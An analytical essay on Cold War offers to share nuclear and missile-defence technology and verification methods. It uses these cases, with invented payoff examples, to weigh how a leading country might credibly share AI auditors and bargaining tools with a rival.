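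Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. Two committees would work on exchanging scientific information and on ways to check compliance. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. The American ambassador, in a telegram to Washington, called this "thoroughly disingenuous" and said that it obscured the basic issue of inspection (*The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, 1946).

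At the end of December, ten of the Commission's twelve members approved a report based on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and the talks continued without result until November 1949.

### Who would give up what, and when

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | The Authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and takes control of them | Countries ban atomic weapons, and the United States destroys its stock |
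| Inspection | Begins with the survey, on every member's territory | Negotiators work it out after the ban |
| American knowledge | Theory during the talks, know-how as the Authority enters each field, weapons research late | A committee plans the exchange of scientific information |
| American bombs | Go once control is working, with no date fixed | Go within three months |
| If the process stops halfway | The United States has its bombs and plants, and knows where Soviet uranium is | The United States has no bombs, and no one has inspected the Soviet Union |

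The consultants had not wanted to write about stages because, Wu recounts, they thought it would build distrust into the plan and mark it as American. Acheson's committee insisted. Vannevar Bush, the government's wartime head of research, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies, so giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviet Union stronger. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wanted stages detailed enough to show where Americans would stand "if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". The consultants then assured their readers that if the effort collapsed partway, the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position" on atomic weapons. The State Department published the report, so Soviet officials could also read this assurance.

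Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, draw lessons from the episode for governing AI. They call the sequence of stages the Americans proposed a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States would give up little in the early stages and could then walk away with a survey of Soviet resources. They treat the early survey as a feature of Baruch's plan, but the consultants had already made control of raw materials the Authority's first job, calling it "an essential prerequisite for all further progress". The sequence therefore had a technical justification, although it also favoured the United States.

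Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, told Truman that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium. He complained that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the Americans could keep making bombs through most of the process.

The United States was also taking a risk, and each government wanted the other to make its irreversible concession first. The consultants conceded that the first disclosures, which could not be taken back, might speed up a hostile bomb programme, conceivably by a year or so. Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm. The Soviet proposal to ban the bomb before agreeing on controls gave him no such assurance, and according to Wu, even the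 Soviet side recognised that nothing guaranteed a control agreement would follow the ban.

### The veto on punishment

Baruch thought the consultants' plan would do little more than warn of a violation. In the speech, he warned that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. That left no time for debate, and he did not want a violator to be able to veto its own punishment. Gromyko refused to weaken the veto on any question of peace and security. The United States and its allies dominated the UN, so the Soviet Union could expect to lose most votes there.

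Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought Baruch's fight over the veto was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without a vote. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto was probably worthless, since war was the only real sanction. The United States had also wanted a veto when it helped write the UN Charter, because it would not let an outside body order its troops into action.

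Baruch's list of punishable acts left out the breach that the Soviet Union had most reason to fear from the United States, which was failing to hand over a plant or a piece of knowledge when a stage of the transfer fell due. The list covered illegal possession of bombs or bomb material, seizing the Authority's plants, interfering with its work and running dangerous projects without a licence. Keeping bombs beyond an agreed date might have counted as illegal possession, but the plan set no date.

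In 1947 the Soviet Union suggested that the control agency could decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Wu thinks the United States may have missed a chance to bargain over which cases would qualify.

### Why the plan failed

The order of steps was a serious obstacle. The two sides argued about it for years, and at one point could not agree on what "destruction" of a bomb meant. But even a fairer order would have faced a problem that Zaidi and Dafoe consider more basic. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it where to strike the Soviet Union, and they find it hard to imagine a scheme that avoided this.

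There is also strong evidence that Stalin would have refused any plan. He had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from his archive showing that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for special inspection bodies. His foreign minister, Molotov, had asked for the proposal because the Soviet position looked weak without one, so it may have been only a debating move. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. He added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either, which leaves open whether a more believable American offer would have changed anything.

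The consultants seem to have been sincere about the American offer. But according to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch and his team preferred no deal to any real compromise, and by mid-1946 the administration had lost hope and was negotiating for propaganda. *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a 2026 forum post about lessons for superintelligent AI, calls the American commitment to disarm a "pinky promise". That is unfair to the consultants, but it is probably close to how the offer looked from Moscow.

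Secrecy made the Americans less willing to compromise. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. His estimate relied partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he would not discuss, so few officials could challenge it. Bush and a colleague had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Hardly anyone knew how small the American arsenal was. A military plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader shares only while it fears it could lose the race, and Groves had persuaded much of the government that the United States could not lose.

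Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several of these causes could each have sunk the plan alone. Stalin's programme and the growing hostility over Europe were probably enough. The plan's failure is therefore weak evidence that bad staging ruins agreements, but it clearly shows that one side can see a sequence as prudent while the other sees the same sequence as a trap.

### Staging the transfer of a verification tool

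In a staged transfer, the side that moves last keeps its advantage longest and can stop once it has what it wanted. The transfer is therefore credible only if, after each stage, both sides would rather continue than stop.

In this example with invented numbers, the leader has an AI auditor that can detect undeclared training of AI models, and wants to use it in the laggard's data centres. The laggard gains 10 from owning the auditor, and the leader loses 4 by giving it away. Opening the data centres exposes secrets, so the laggard loses 6, while the leader gains 6 from seeing inside. If both carry out the whole deal, the laggard gains 4 overall and the leader gains 2. The table shows each side's running total under three possible orders.

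| Order | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard opens everything, then the leader hands over the tool in two halves | Laggard −6, leader +6 | Laggard −1, leader +4 | Laggard +4, leader +2 |
| Leader hands over the tool in two halves, then the laggard opens everything | Laggard +5, leader −2 | Laggard +10, leader −4 | Laggard +4, leader +2 |
| Both give a third at each step | Laggard +1.3, leader +0.7 | Laggard +2.7, leader +1.3 | Laggard +4, leader +2 |

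If the laggard opens all its sites first, as in the American plan, the leader does best by stopping after step 1. The laggard expects this, so it never starts. If the leader goes first, as in the Soviet plan, the laggard does best by stopping after step 2, so the leader never starts. If they instead exchange a third at a time, both are better off after each step than before it. For example, the leader might first hand over the part of the auditor that checks chip inventories, then the part that reads electricity records, then the part that analyses training runs, while the laggard opens a third of its sites each time.

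This works only if both sides of each exchange happen at the same time. If the laggard has to open its sites first, the leader can save 1.3 by keeping the part it owes. The leader might hand over the early parts to secure later inspections, but no inspections follow step 3. The laggard therefore refuses to open its last sites, which makes step 2 the final one, and the same reasoning then rules out step 2 and step 1. Smaller steps reduce what either side can lose at once, but there is still a last step. Something has to be at stake after it, such as a bond that the leader would forfeit, or updates to the auditor that continue for as long as the inspections do.

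Software is also harder to transfer in stages than atomic plants were. The consultants distinguished knowledge, which people can pass on in words or formulas, from facilities, which take years to build or move. If the plan had collapsed, the American plants would still have been in Tennessee and Washington State. A leader that has handed over model weights cannot get them back, and a third of an AI auditor may be much less than a third as useful as a complete one. The laggard would probably open its least sensitive sites first.

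Completing the last stage may not free the laggard from relying on the leader's promises either. Zaidi and Dafoe note that more nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops mattering. The leader may have a better auditor by the time it hands over the last part of the current one, and the laggard would then need a promise about the new one too.

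### A laggard that raced

The Soviet Union responded to the American lead by racing, while the talk of preventive attack came from the leader's side. Zaidi and Dafoe list several American generals who favoured using force before the Soviet Union had a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who urged the United States at least to threaten war. In their account, the United States held back because the public was tired of war, officials were overconfident about their lead, and the country lacked the means. It had 13 bombs at the end of 1947, and its planners struggled to choose targets because they knew so little about Soviet sites.

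Inspections under the American plan could have identified some of those targets. Soviet officials feared this, and Wallace raised it with Truman. A laggard that opened up to a leader's verification tools could likewise become easier to attack. The auditor that Forethought sketches, which reports only its conclusions and then deletes the data, might avoid this if the laggard could be sure that the leader had not built in a way to leak the data.

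The episode is weak evidence on whether sharing would stop a laggard from attacking, because the Soviet Union had no strong motive for a preventive attack. Stalin does not seem to have feared the bomb much. He thought he could catch up, or make up for the gap with conventional forces. In Fearon's terms, he did not expect his chance of winning to fall, so he had little to lose by waiting. A laggard that expects an AI lead to keep widening would expect to lose more by waiting. The Soviet case does test whether a staged offer can persuade a laggard to stop racing. The offer failed to do so, and the Soviet Union continued its crash programme throughout the negotiations, according to OSTI's *International control*, a US Department of Energy history.

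## A promise to share later: Reagan's offer of missile defence technology

Four decades after the Baruch Plan, which concerned plants and bombs that the United States already had, President Ronald Reagan offered the Soviet Union a technology that did not yet exist. In a speech on 23 March 1983 he asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". In the research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), scientists studied lasers, particle beams and interceptors, some of them in space, that might destroy missiles in flight. Six days after the speech, Reagan told reporters that a future president could give the same defence to the Soviet Union to show that neither country still needed its missiles. He repeated the offer to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at two summits, but Gorbachev did not believe it.

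### Why a shield looked like a weapon

Each country deterred the other by being able to retaliate after a surprise attack. A shield that let some missiles through would give little protection against a full attack, but it might stop most of a retaliation already weakened by a surprise attack.

Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, a surprise attack destroys 900 of the victim's, and an American shield stops nine warheads in ten (these numbers are invented). If the Soviet Union attacked first, 100 warheads would get through. If the United States attacked first, the Soviet Union would have 100 warheads left to fire back, and only 10 would get through. An American leader might then think the United States could strike first and survive the retaliation.

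Sharing would remove most of this danger. If the Soviet Union had the same shield, only 100 warheads from the American first strike would arrive. They would destroy about 90 Soviet warheads, and 91 of the remaining 910 would get through in reply, nearly as many as if neither side had a shield. But if the American shield came first, the Soviet Union would be exposed until its own was working.

Gorbachev made the same argument when he met Reagan in Geneva on 19 November 1985. The National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1985) records him saying that any shield could be pierced, so it made sense only as a defence against a retaliatory strike. He added that the Soviet Union would respond by building up its forces to "smash your shield", using a simpler and more effective system than the American one. Like Stalin, Gorbachev expected to make up for an American lead, so this case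 too shows more about whether a laggard will believe an offer to share than about whether sharing prevents war.

### How the offer changed

In the same session Reagan said that the two countries should share the technology if it worked, and that neither should deploy it before the other did. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1985), he proposed the next day that Soviet scientists visit American laboratories to confirm that SDI was not an offensive weapon. These visits would have given them some access immediately. Gorbachev agreed to open laboratories only if the two countries first banned space weapons, presumably because inspecting the programme would have meant accepting it.

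Gorbachev then asked why Reagan would not believe that the Soviet Union would never attack. Reagan replied that no individual could tell Americans to rely on "his personal faith rather than on sound defense". Reagan was asking the Soviet Union to rely on an American president's word in much the same way when he offered to share missile defence technology later.

By July 1986 the White House had put the offer in writing. Its *Consultations on a Response to General Secretary Gorbachev* (1986) contains a draft of a letter that Reagan planned to send. Until the end of 1991, both countries would limit themselves to research and testing allowed by the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which tightly restricted missile defences. Each side could watch the other's feasibility tests. They would also immediately sign a new treaty requiring either country, if it decided to deploy a defence, to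 share the benefits, provided that both agreed to eliminate their offensive ballistic missiles. If they failed to negotiate the details within two years, either could deploy alone after six months' notice.

The last condition greatly weakened the promise. A leader that preferred not to share its shield could let the talks fail, wait six months and deploy alone. If it offered a plan as soon as the research period ended, it could deploy by the middle of 1994.

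Reagan and Gorbachev met again in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) records Reagan saying on the first morning that the United States would be obliged to share the system if tests in front of Soviet witnesses showed that it was practical. He added that a treaty signed now would bind later presidents.

The written American proposals in the final session did not mention sharing. *Cold War* (1986), the State Department's record of that session, gives the text of the last proposal. The two countries would stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and eliminate their ballistic missiles by the end of 1996, after which either could deploy defences. Reagan gave only a spoken assurance that the United States would make its defence available to the Soviet Union.

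| Occasion | What Reagan offered to share | Condition or timing | If the two sides could not agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, November 1985, spoken | A defence, if research produced one | Neither side deploys before the other | Not settled |
| Draft letter, July 1986 | The "benefits" of a deployed system | After 1991, with an agreement to eliminate ballistic missiles | Either side may deploy alone after two years of talks and six months' notice |
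| Reykjavik, 11 October 1986, spoken | A system that had passed tests before Soviet witnesses | Two years to negotiate sharing and the elimination of missiles | Not settled |
| Reykjavik, final American text, 12 October 1986 | Nothing in the text | – | Either side may deploy after 1996 |

The summit broke down because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI research and testing to laboratories for the ten years, and Reagan refused. But this dispute would have mattered less if Gorbachev had believed the Soviet Union would share in whatever the tests produced. He told Reagan he could not go home and say that his country would cut its missiles while the United States developed a space defence able to destroy the rest.

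### Milk factories

The National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) records Gorbachev saying on the afternoon of 11 October that he could not take the offer to share seriously. He said the United States would not even give the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or "milk factories". Handing over high technology would be "a second American Revolution", he said, and that would not happen. At Geneva he had pointed out that the United States did not share its most advanced technology even with its allies.

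Gorbachev was judging Reagan's promise by what American officials allowed at the time. Western governments had coordinated an embargo on strategic goods since 1950, and an American directive of 1974 barred the sale of the most powerful computers to communist countries. A missile shield would have needed computers at least as powerful. Reagan himself had restricted exports of oil and gas equipment in December 1981, after the Polish government declared martial law. He could have relaxed some of these rules in 1986, at much less risk than giving away a missile shield, and that would have given Gorbachev some reason to believe him.

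Reagan's officials did not plan to set the export rules aside for SDI. His science adviser, George Keyworth, had suggested putting space-based defences under joint American and Soviet control. In July 1986 the national security adviser, John Poindexter, reported to Reagan in *Interagency Study on Sharing Strategic Defense Benefits with the Soviets* that officials had found joint control might let the Soviet Union secretly disable the system or learn how to defeat it. The study required any other scheme to show credibly that the United States was not seeking superiority, to withstand countermeasures, and to be consistent with American policy on technology transfer, which existed largely to keep advanced technology away from the Soviet Union.

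Poindexter did not reject sharing altogether. The study listed options from passing on research results to handing over the technology itself, and he promised to keep looking for the best one. This range shows how vague the commitment was. An American government could have said it was sharing the benefits whether it gave the Soviet Union a working system, a set of reports or a place under an American shield.

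SDI did not exist yet when Reagan made the offer, and no one could specify what the United States would have to share if the research succeeded, or test whether the Soviet version would work as well as the American one. The chance that the research would fail did not weaken the offer, because the Soviet Union would then have had no American shield to fear and would have lost nothing by not receiving one.

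Reagan would also have left office before he could deliver anything. According to National Security Council talking points from June 1986, his administration could not achieve his vision for SDI and was several years from a decision to deploy. His second term ended in January 1989, nearly eight years before the date in the final Reykjavik text. A treaty might have bound his successors, as he said, but he was also proposing to override parts of the ABM Treaty, which had no expiry date. The United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002, after giving the required six months' notice.

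Later presidents would also have had to persuade the public. When Reagan defended sharing in a televised debate in 1984, his opponent, Walter Mondale, attacked it as giving away America's most advanced technology.

### Whether Reagan meant it

There is good evidence that Reagan meant the offer. In June 1986 he gave his senior officials private guidance on arms control, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces. He wrote that the Soviets opposed SDI because they "genuinely believe that we seek a first-strike advantage", and he wanted a proposal that would answer this fear. Either side would share its system after the two had observed the tests together, and eventually all "responsible nations" would have one. Because the guidance was private, he was not writing it to impress Moscow. A historian writing in War on the Rocks describes being sceptical at first that Reagan wanted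 to abolish nuclear weapons, and becoming steadily more convinced while reading the declassified records.

In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for the morning of 12 October, Reagan also says that the United States would share out of self-interest, because a technology that everyone had would threaten no one. The day before, he had told Gorbachev that he would give up the project himself if he thought others would not benefit. Gorbachev replied that he did not think Reagan knew what the project contained.

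But even a sincere president could not guarantee what later presidents would want. Once the United States had a working shield and the Soviet Union did not, a new president might have seen a large military advantage in keeping it that way, so Fearon's commitment problem can arise without anyone lying. The proposed treaty was supposed to bind Reagan's successors to share the shield, but some of his officials also wanted the treaty to make sure that those successors built it. George Shultz, the Secretary of State, told Reagan in June 1986 that the main aim was "how to lock in SDI" for later administrations, and Reagan agreed that his proposal would do so.

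Several people who knew the negotiations thought Gorbachev should have accepted anyway. Jack Matlock, a Reagan adviser who later became ambassador to Moscow, said Gorbachev made a "strategic error" at Geneva by not asking for a written commitment (National Security Archive, 2005). *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) calls the offer "apparently sincere" and suggests that Washington would have been under pressure to deliver if Gorbachev had "pocketed" it. It adds that the American military and foreign policy establishment would probably have fought it hard.

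This argument is strongest for Geneva, where Gorbachev could have asked for a text without conceding anything. By Reykjavik, accepting the offer meant allowing tests outside the laboratory and giving up missiles while the tests went on. The Soviet adviser Georgy Arbatov told the American negotiators that their position required "an exceptional level of trust". Even so, within three weeks Gorbachev was ready to allow tests in the air and at sites on the ground, though not in space. He could concede this without trusting the promise to share, because he could see for himself whether the Americans were testing in space.

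### Two smaller plans after the Cold War

In January 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, revived the idea by proposing that Russia and the United States build and run a global missile defence together. That June he and President George H. W. Bush agreed to study a Global Protection System against limited missile attacks, with shared early warning and cooperation on technology. Dennis Ross and Georgy Mamedov led the talks, which made some progress on early warning. But the larger American plans would have required changes to the ABM Treaty, which many Russian officials wanted to keep. After Bush lost the election in November, Bill Clinton's administration preferred to keep the treaty as it was and concentrate on defences against shorter-range missiles. It let the talks lapse, even though the two governments were on far better terms than in 1986.

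In January 1995 Russian radar operators briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack. The next sharing plan, which Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed in June 2000, covered information but not technology. American and Russian officers would work together at a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow and share data on missile launches from the satellites and radars their countries already had. The centre never opened. The governments argued over Russian taxes on American equipment and liability for accidents, and their dispute about missile defence set the project back further.

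The United States and Russia had already shown that a joint warning centre could work. Around New Year 2000, when people feared that computers would misread the date, Russian officers spent several weeks at an air force base in Colorado watching American warning data alongside their hosts. That temporary centre had a fixed deadline and used equipment that was already running, while the permanent one needed a building, a legal agreement and years of goodwill. Even existing tools may not reach a rival if the leader in AI signs an agreement before settling the practical arrangements.

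### Promising future AI tools or handing over present ones

A leader in AI bargaining and verification tools could promise to share its best tools once they are ready, or offer the ones it has today.

A laggard would probably judge the promise by the leader's export policy, as Gorbachev did. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has relaxed some of the rules, and American officials object when Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones. If Washington promised China its best AI auditor of 2030, Chinese officials could reasonably ask why it would not sell them its best chips now. Washington might have a good answer, since chips can train any model, including military ones, while an auditor might only check compliance. But that answer would be more convincing if American officials had already licensed an auditor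 for export.

The promise holds only if a later government keeps it, export officials approve the transfer, and the version that arrives is as good as the leader's own. If the laggard gives each of these an independent 90% chance, it can be only about 73% confident in the whole promise. In the earlier example of fighting now or waiting, the laggard needed to be about 78% confident to wait, even when access would close the whole gap. If the leader handed over a tool today, the laggard would know that officials had approved the transfer and could test how well the tool worked, but it would still have to trust the leader about the next version.

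The leader might have more reason to hold back a verification tool than a bargaining tool. Poindexter's officials feared that sharing a missile shield would teach the Soviet Union how to get past it. A laggard with its own copy of an AI auditor could likewise feed it doctored records until it found some that passed. The leader could reduce this risk by having the auditor check the records against evidence that is hard for the laggard to fake, such as electricity use measured by outside instruments.

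AI development moves faster than missile defence did, which may make a promise to share easier to believe. Reagan's promise was for the mid-1990s. A leader that expects to have a better auditor in six months could promise to deliver it then, probably under the same government. If the leader shared each new version on a fixed date, the laggard would find out within months whether the leader kept its word. The laggard would still be exposed if a single version gave the leader a decisive advantage, because the leader would then have the most to gain by missing the next date.

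## Joint development: the 1988 nuclear test experiment and US–China work on AI

Gorbachev did not believe that the United States would share its missile defences, but less than two years after Reykjavik he let American scientists measure a nuclear explosion at a Soviet test site. Soviet scientists had measured one in Nevada four weeks earlier. In this exchange, called the Joint Verification Experiment, each side used its own instruments on the other's territory and kept its own readings, so neither had to rely on a promise of future help. The experiment helped settle an argument that had held up two treaties for more than a decade. British and Norwegian scientists later went further by building a single verification instrument together.

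### The 150-kiloton dispute

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 not to test nuclear weapons with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. A companion treaty of 1976 covered nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals. Neither country ratified the treaties at the time, though both promised to respect the limit. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, which Soviet officials denied.

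American analysts estimated the yield of Soviet tests from seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometres away. The magnitude m of the waves rises with the yield Y roughly as

m = a + b·log₁₀(Y)

For large explosions, b is about 0.75. The constant a depends on the rock beneath the test site. It is about 0.35 higher for Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, than for Nevada, where hotter rock deep underground absorbs more of the waves. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9, so a legal explosion of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 440. American analysts did make a correction, but they disagreed about how large it should be, and they had never checked it by measuring a Soviet weapons test at the site. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reported that the seismic evidence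 was consistent with Soviet compliance.

The Reagan administration wanted a different method, called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb's shaft, and the shock wave from the explosion crushes and shortens it. Electrical pulses sent down the cable bounce back from the crushed point, and their timing shows how fast the shock wave is spreading. The wave spreads faster in a bigger explosion, so engineers can estimate the explosion's size from its speed. American officials put the error at about 30%, compared with a factor of two for the seismic methods they were using.

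Soviet officials preferred seismic monitoring and feared that CORRTEX cables so close to a bomb would pick up clues to its design. CORRTEX works only if the host announces a test and lets the other side drill beside it, and it is less accurate for small explosions. It could therefore check the 150-kiloton limit but not the complete ban on testing that Gorbachev wanted, and critics suspected that the administration favored it partly for that reason.

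In March 1986 Reagan invited Soviet scientists to Nevada to examine CORRTEX and see it in use. Gorbachev, who had suspended Soviet tests and was pressing for a complete ban, declined. That summer a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near Semipalatinsk. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987 and required the Americans to switch off the instruments during its tests.

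### Two explosions and two protocols

The two governments opened talks on testing in November 1987 and agreed the next month to try out both methods at both sites. Each side sent a team to inspect the other's site in January 1988, and the foreign ministers signed a detailed agreement in Moscow at the end of May. Each country would set off one explosion of 100 to 150 kilotons, which the other would measure with cables at the test site and with seismometers at home. They also exchanged data on five past tests each so that both could calibrate their seismic formulas.

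The Nevada test took place on 17 August 1988 and the Semipalatinsk test on 14 September. Dozens of American and Soviet specialists spent weeks at each other's test sites, drilling and installing equipment alongside their hosts. To protect the bomb designs, the two sides agreed on devices that blocked electrical signals unrelated to the yield.

The results gave both sides support for their positions. CORRTEX had worked on foreign soil without revealing a weapon's design. The American seismologists Lynn Sykes and Göran Ekström found that an estimate of the Soviet test's yield from distant seismic waves came close to the on-site measurement, as Soviet officials had argued it would. The new protocols to the two treaties, which Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed in June 1990, therefore allowed both methods. For weapons tests planned above 50 kilotons, the other side could take on-site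 measurements and record seismic waves at stations inside the host country. The US Senate approved the treaties by 98 votes to 0, and they came into force on 11 December 1990.

The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October, seven weeks earlier. American scientists had spent years working out how to measure Soviet tests accurately, but they gained the treaty right to do so only after the tests had ended. The United States continued testing until 1992, so Soviet and later Russian teams could make slightly more use of the arrangement.

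Relations were already improving, which may also have helped the experiment succeed. In December 1987 the two governments had signed a treaty that abolished their intermediate-range missiles and provided for on-site inspections. They were near equals in nuclear testing, and each had a method it understood and wanted the other to accept. A country behind in AI might have no comparable method to offer. The experiment did not remove a motive for attack either, since neither country expected the other's advantage in measuring explosions to make it lose a war.

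### An instrument that shows only a light

In 1988 each side used equipment it had built itself, but in 2007 Britain and Norway began designing one instrument for both the host and the inspectors to use. A country that agrees to dismantle a nuclear warhead has to prove that a sealed container holds one, but it will not let foreigners see how the weapon works. The NPT also forbids nuclear-armed states to help others build a bomb, so Britain could not have let Norwegian inspectors study a real warhead.

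The instrument, called an information barrier, is a closed box containing a gamma-ray detector. Plutonium gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, and their relative strength indicates whether the plutonium is weapons-grade. The full readings might reveal more than the grade, so the electronics analyse them inside the box and show the inspectors only a green or a red light. In a 2009 exercise the two countries swapped roles. Norway played Torland, a nuclear-armed state dismantling a warhead, and British officials played inspectors from Luvania, a state without nuclear weapons. A cobalt source stood in for the plutonium.

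The host must be sure that the box records no secrets, and the inspectors must be sure that they can trust its green light. If both help design the box, both can check every part. But either side could tamper with a box when left alone with it, and the host will not let inspectors take apart a box that has just measured a real warhead. One solution is to make several identical boxes and choose among them at random. Suppose there are ten and the host has secretly altered one. Before the measurement, the inspectors pick one to use and take apart five of the others. They have a 10% chance of using the altered box and a 50% chance of finding it.

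Britain and Norway are allies, and neither was trying to cheat, so the exercise was an easier test than one between rivals would be. A green light also shows only that the container holds weapons-grade plutonium, not that it holds a working warhead. Two rivals, the United States and Russia, worked with the IAEA from 1996 to 2002 on a similar system that would let inspectors check plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning its classified properties, but the two governments never used it.

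### What a laggard gains from building the tool

A laggard cannot easily trust an AI auditor that the leader built alone, which is one reason to build it together. Joint development also gives the laggard staff who understand the auditor well enough to repair it, adapt it to new kinds of data centre and judge when its answers are unreliable. A laggard that received only the finished program might have to rely on the leader for all of this. The contacts between the two sides' staff can also be useful. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, became Russia's minister of atomic energy in 1992, and the weapons laboratories that had met through the experiment went on to cooperate on securing Russian nuclear material.

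If the laggard keeps its own copy of a jointly built tool, the leader cannot take it back. In the earlier example of fighting now or waiting, secure access can matter more than the quality of the tool. Suppose the leader offers revocable access that would close the whole gap, but the laggard is only 70% confident that it will last. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 0.46 + 0.3 × 0.19 = 0.38, less than the 0.40 from attacking. If a jointly built tool closes only most of the gap, but the laggard is 97% sure of keeping it, waiting is worth 0.97 × 0.415 + 0.03 × 0.19 = 0.41, slightly more than attacking.

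The copy will still become outdated as the leader builds better auditors. Unlike a country that received a finished program, the laggard would have staff who could try to improve its copy, but with fewer chips and weaker models they would probably fall behind again.

Joint development suits verification tools better than bargaining tools. Both sides want an auditor to answer an agreed question correctly, but they want opposite things from a negotiating delegate. Neither side would let a rival help train a delegate that has access to the minimum terms that side would accept. The two sides could jointly build the neutral mediator in Forethought's sketch, because each has to trust it with private information. Each side would bring its own delegate to the mediator, and the leader's delegate would still be better.

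### What joint development costs

The first drawback of joint development is that it is slow. The treaties came into force three years after the decision to hold the 1988 experiment. Large joint projects are also often late. The ITER fusion reactor, which several rival powers are building together, was nine years behind schedule by 2025.

Even a short delay can undo the benefit. If the tool that closes most of the gap arrives one period after the leader's advantage has matured, the leader can demand everything until then, since the laggard would rather wait for the tool than fight on bad terms. Waiting is now worth 0.1 + 0 + 0.81 × 0.35 = 0.38 instead of 0.415, so the laggard attacks before the advantage matures, even if it is certain that the tool will come. A tool that closed the whole gap could arrive one period late without provoking an attack, but not two. Joint development is therefore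 a poor response to a lead that is about to become decisive, unless the leader provides some other access in the meantime.

The second drawback is that each side learns things the other would rather keep secret. In 1988, blocking a few electrical signals was enough to prevent this. An AI auditor might have to read training records, chip logs and source code, and engineers cannot design the auditor without knowing roughly what those look like. The engineers would also learn what it cannot detect, which would help either government cheat.

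Finally, the side that supplies the best components can keep some control after both sides have their copies. An AI auditor needs chips and might need to be built on a strong general model. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, argues that Chinese officials would rather accept weaker performance for a time and encourage domestic suppliers such as Huawei than use American chips in their AI systems, because the United States could exploit the dependence whenever it chose. A jointly built auditor that ran well only on the newest American chips would leave China with the same dependence. The partners could design the auditor for chips that both can make, though it would be somewhat slower or less accurate.

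### Which AI research rivals could share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compared the dangers of working with a rival in four areas of research. They distinguish coordination, in which countries pursue a common goal separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. The 1988 experiment was collaboration, and they cite it as having helped arms control.

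Their historical cases suggest why a leader might share at all. In the early 1960s, they write, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Americans were safer if Soviet bombs had locks, and the early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons. The Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, protected secrets in a different way. Members agreed in advance how sharp the cameras could be, and the observed country could inspect the aircraft or supply its own.

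The study considers four risks. Joint research might advance AI capabilities for everyone, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets about other important technology, or give the rival a chance for sabotage.

| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Unlikely, though some methods could uncover unknown properties of a model | Avoidable if the tool checks only agreed claims | Possible, for example chip designs or data-centre security | A hidden backdoor could let a rival fake compliance |
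| Protocols and best practices | Unlikely, since they write down what people already know | Minimal | Avoidable if they leave out national security | Little, though states may promote standards that favour their own firms |
| Shared infrastructure | Possible, because it has many uses | Less likely to go unnoticed, since all partners can watch the shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems | Partners could misuse computing power or insert backdoors |
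| Evaluations of models | Mostly indirect | Methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities can also improve it | Possible, for example in tests of cyberattack skills | Little from shared test questions, more from joint testing |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification mechanisms and protocols to be less challenging to cooperate on than the other two areas. They consider verification relatively safe because it usually confirms a claim that one side has already made. A tool that checks how much computing power went into a training run need not help anyone train a better model. The Forethought auditor would fall under what they call verifiable audits, whose results others can check. Their comparison does not include a joint AI mediator. A mediator would need a capable general model that understood strategy, so it would probably carry more of the risks they see in shared infrastructure.

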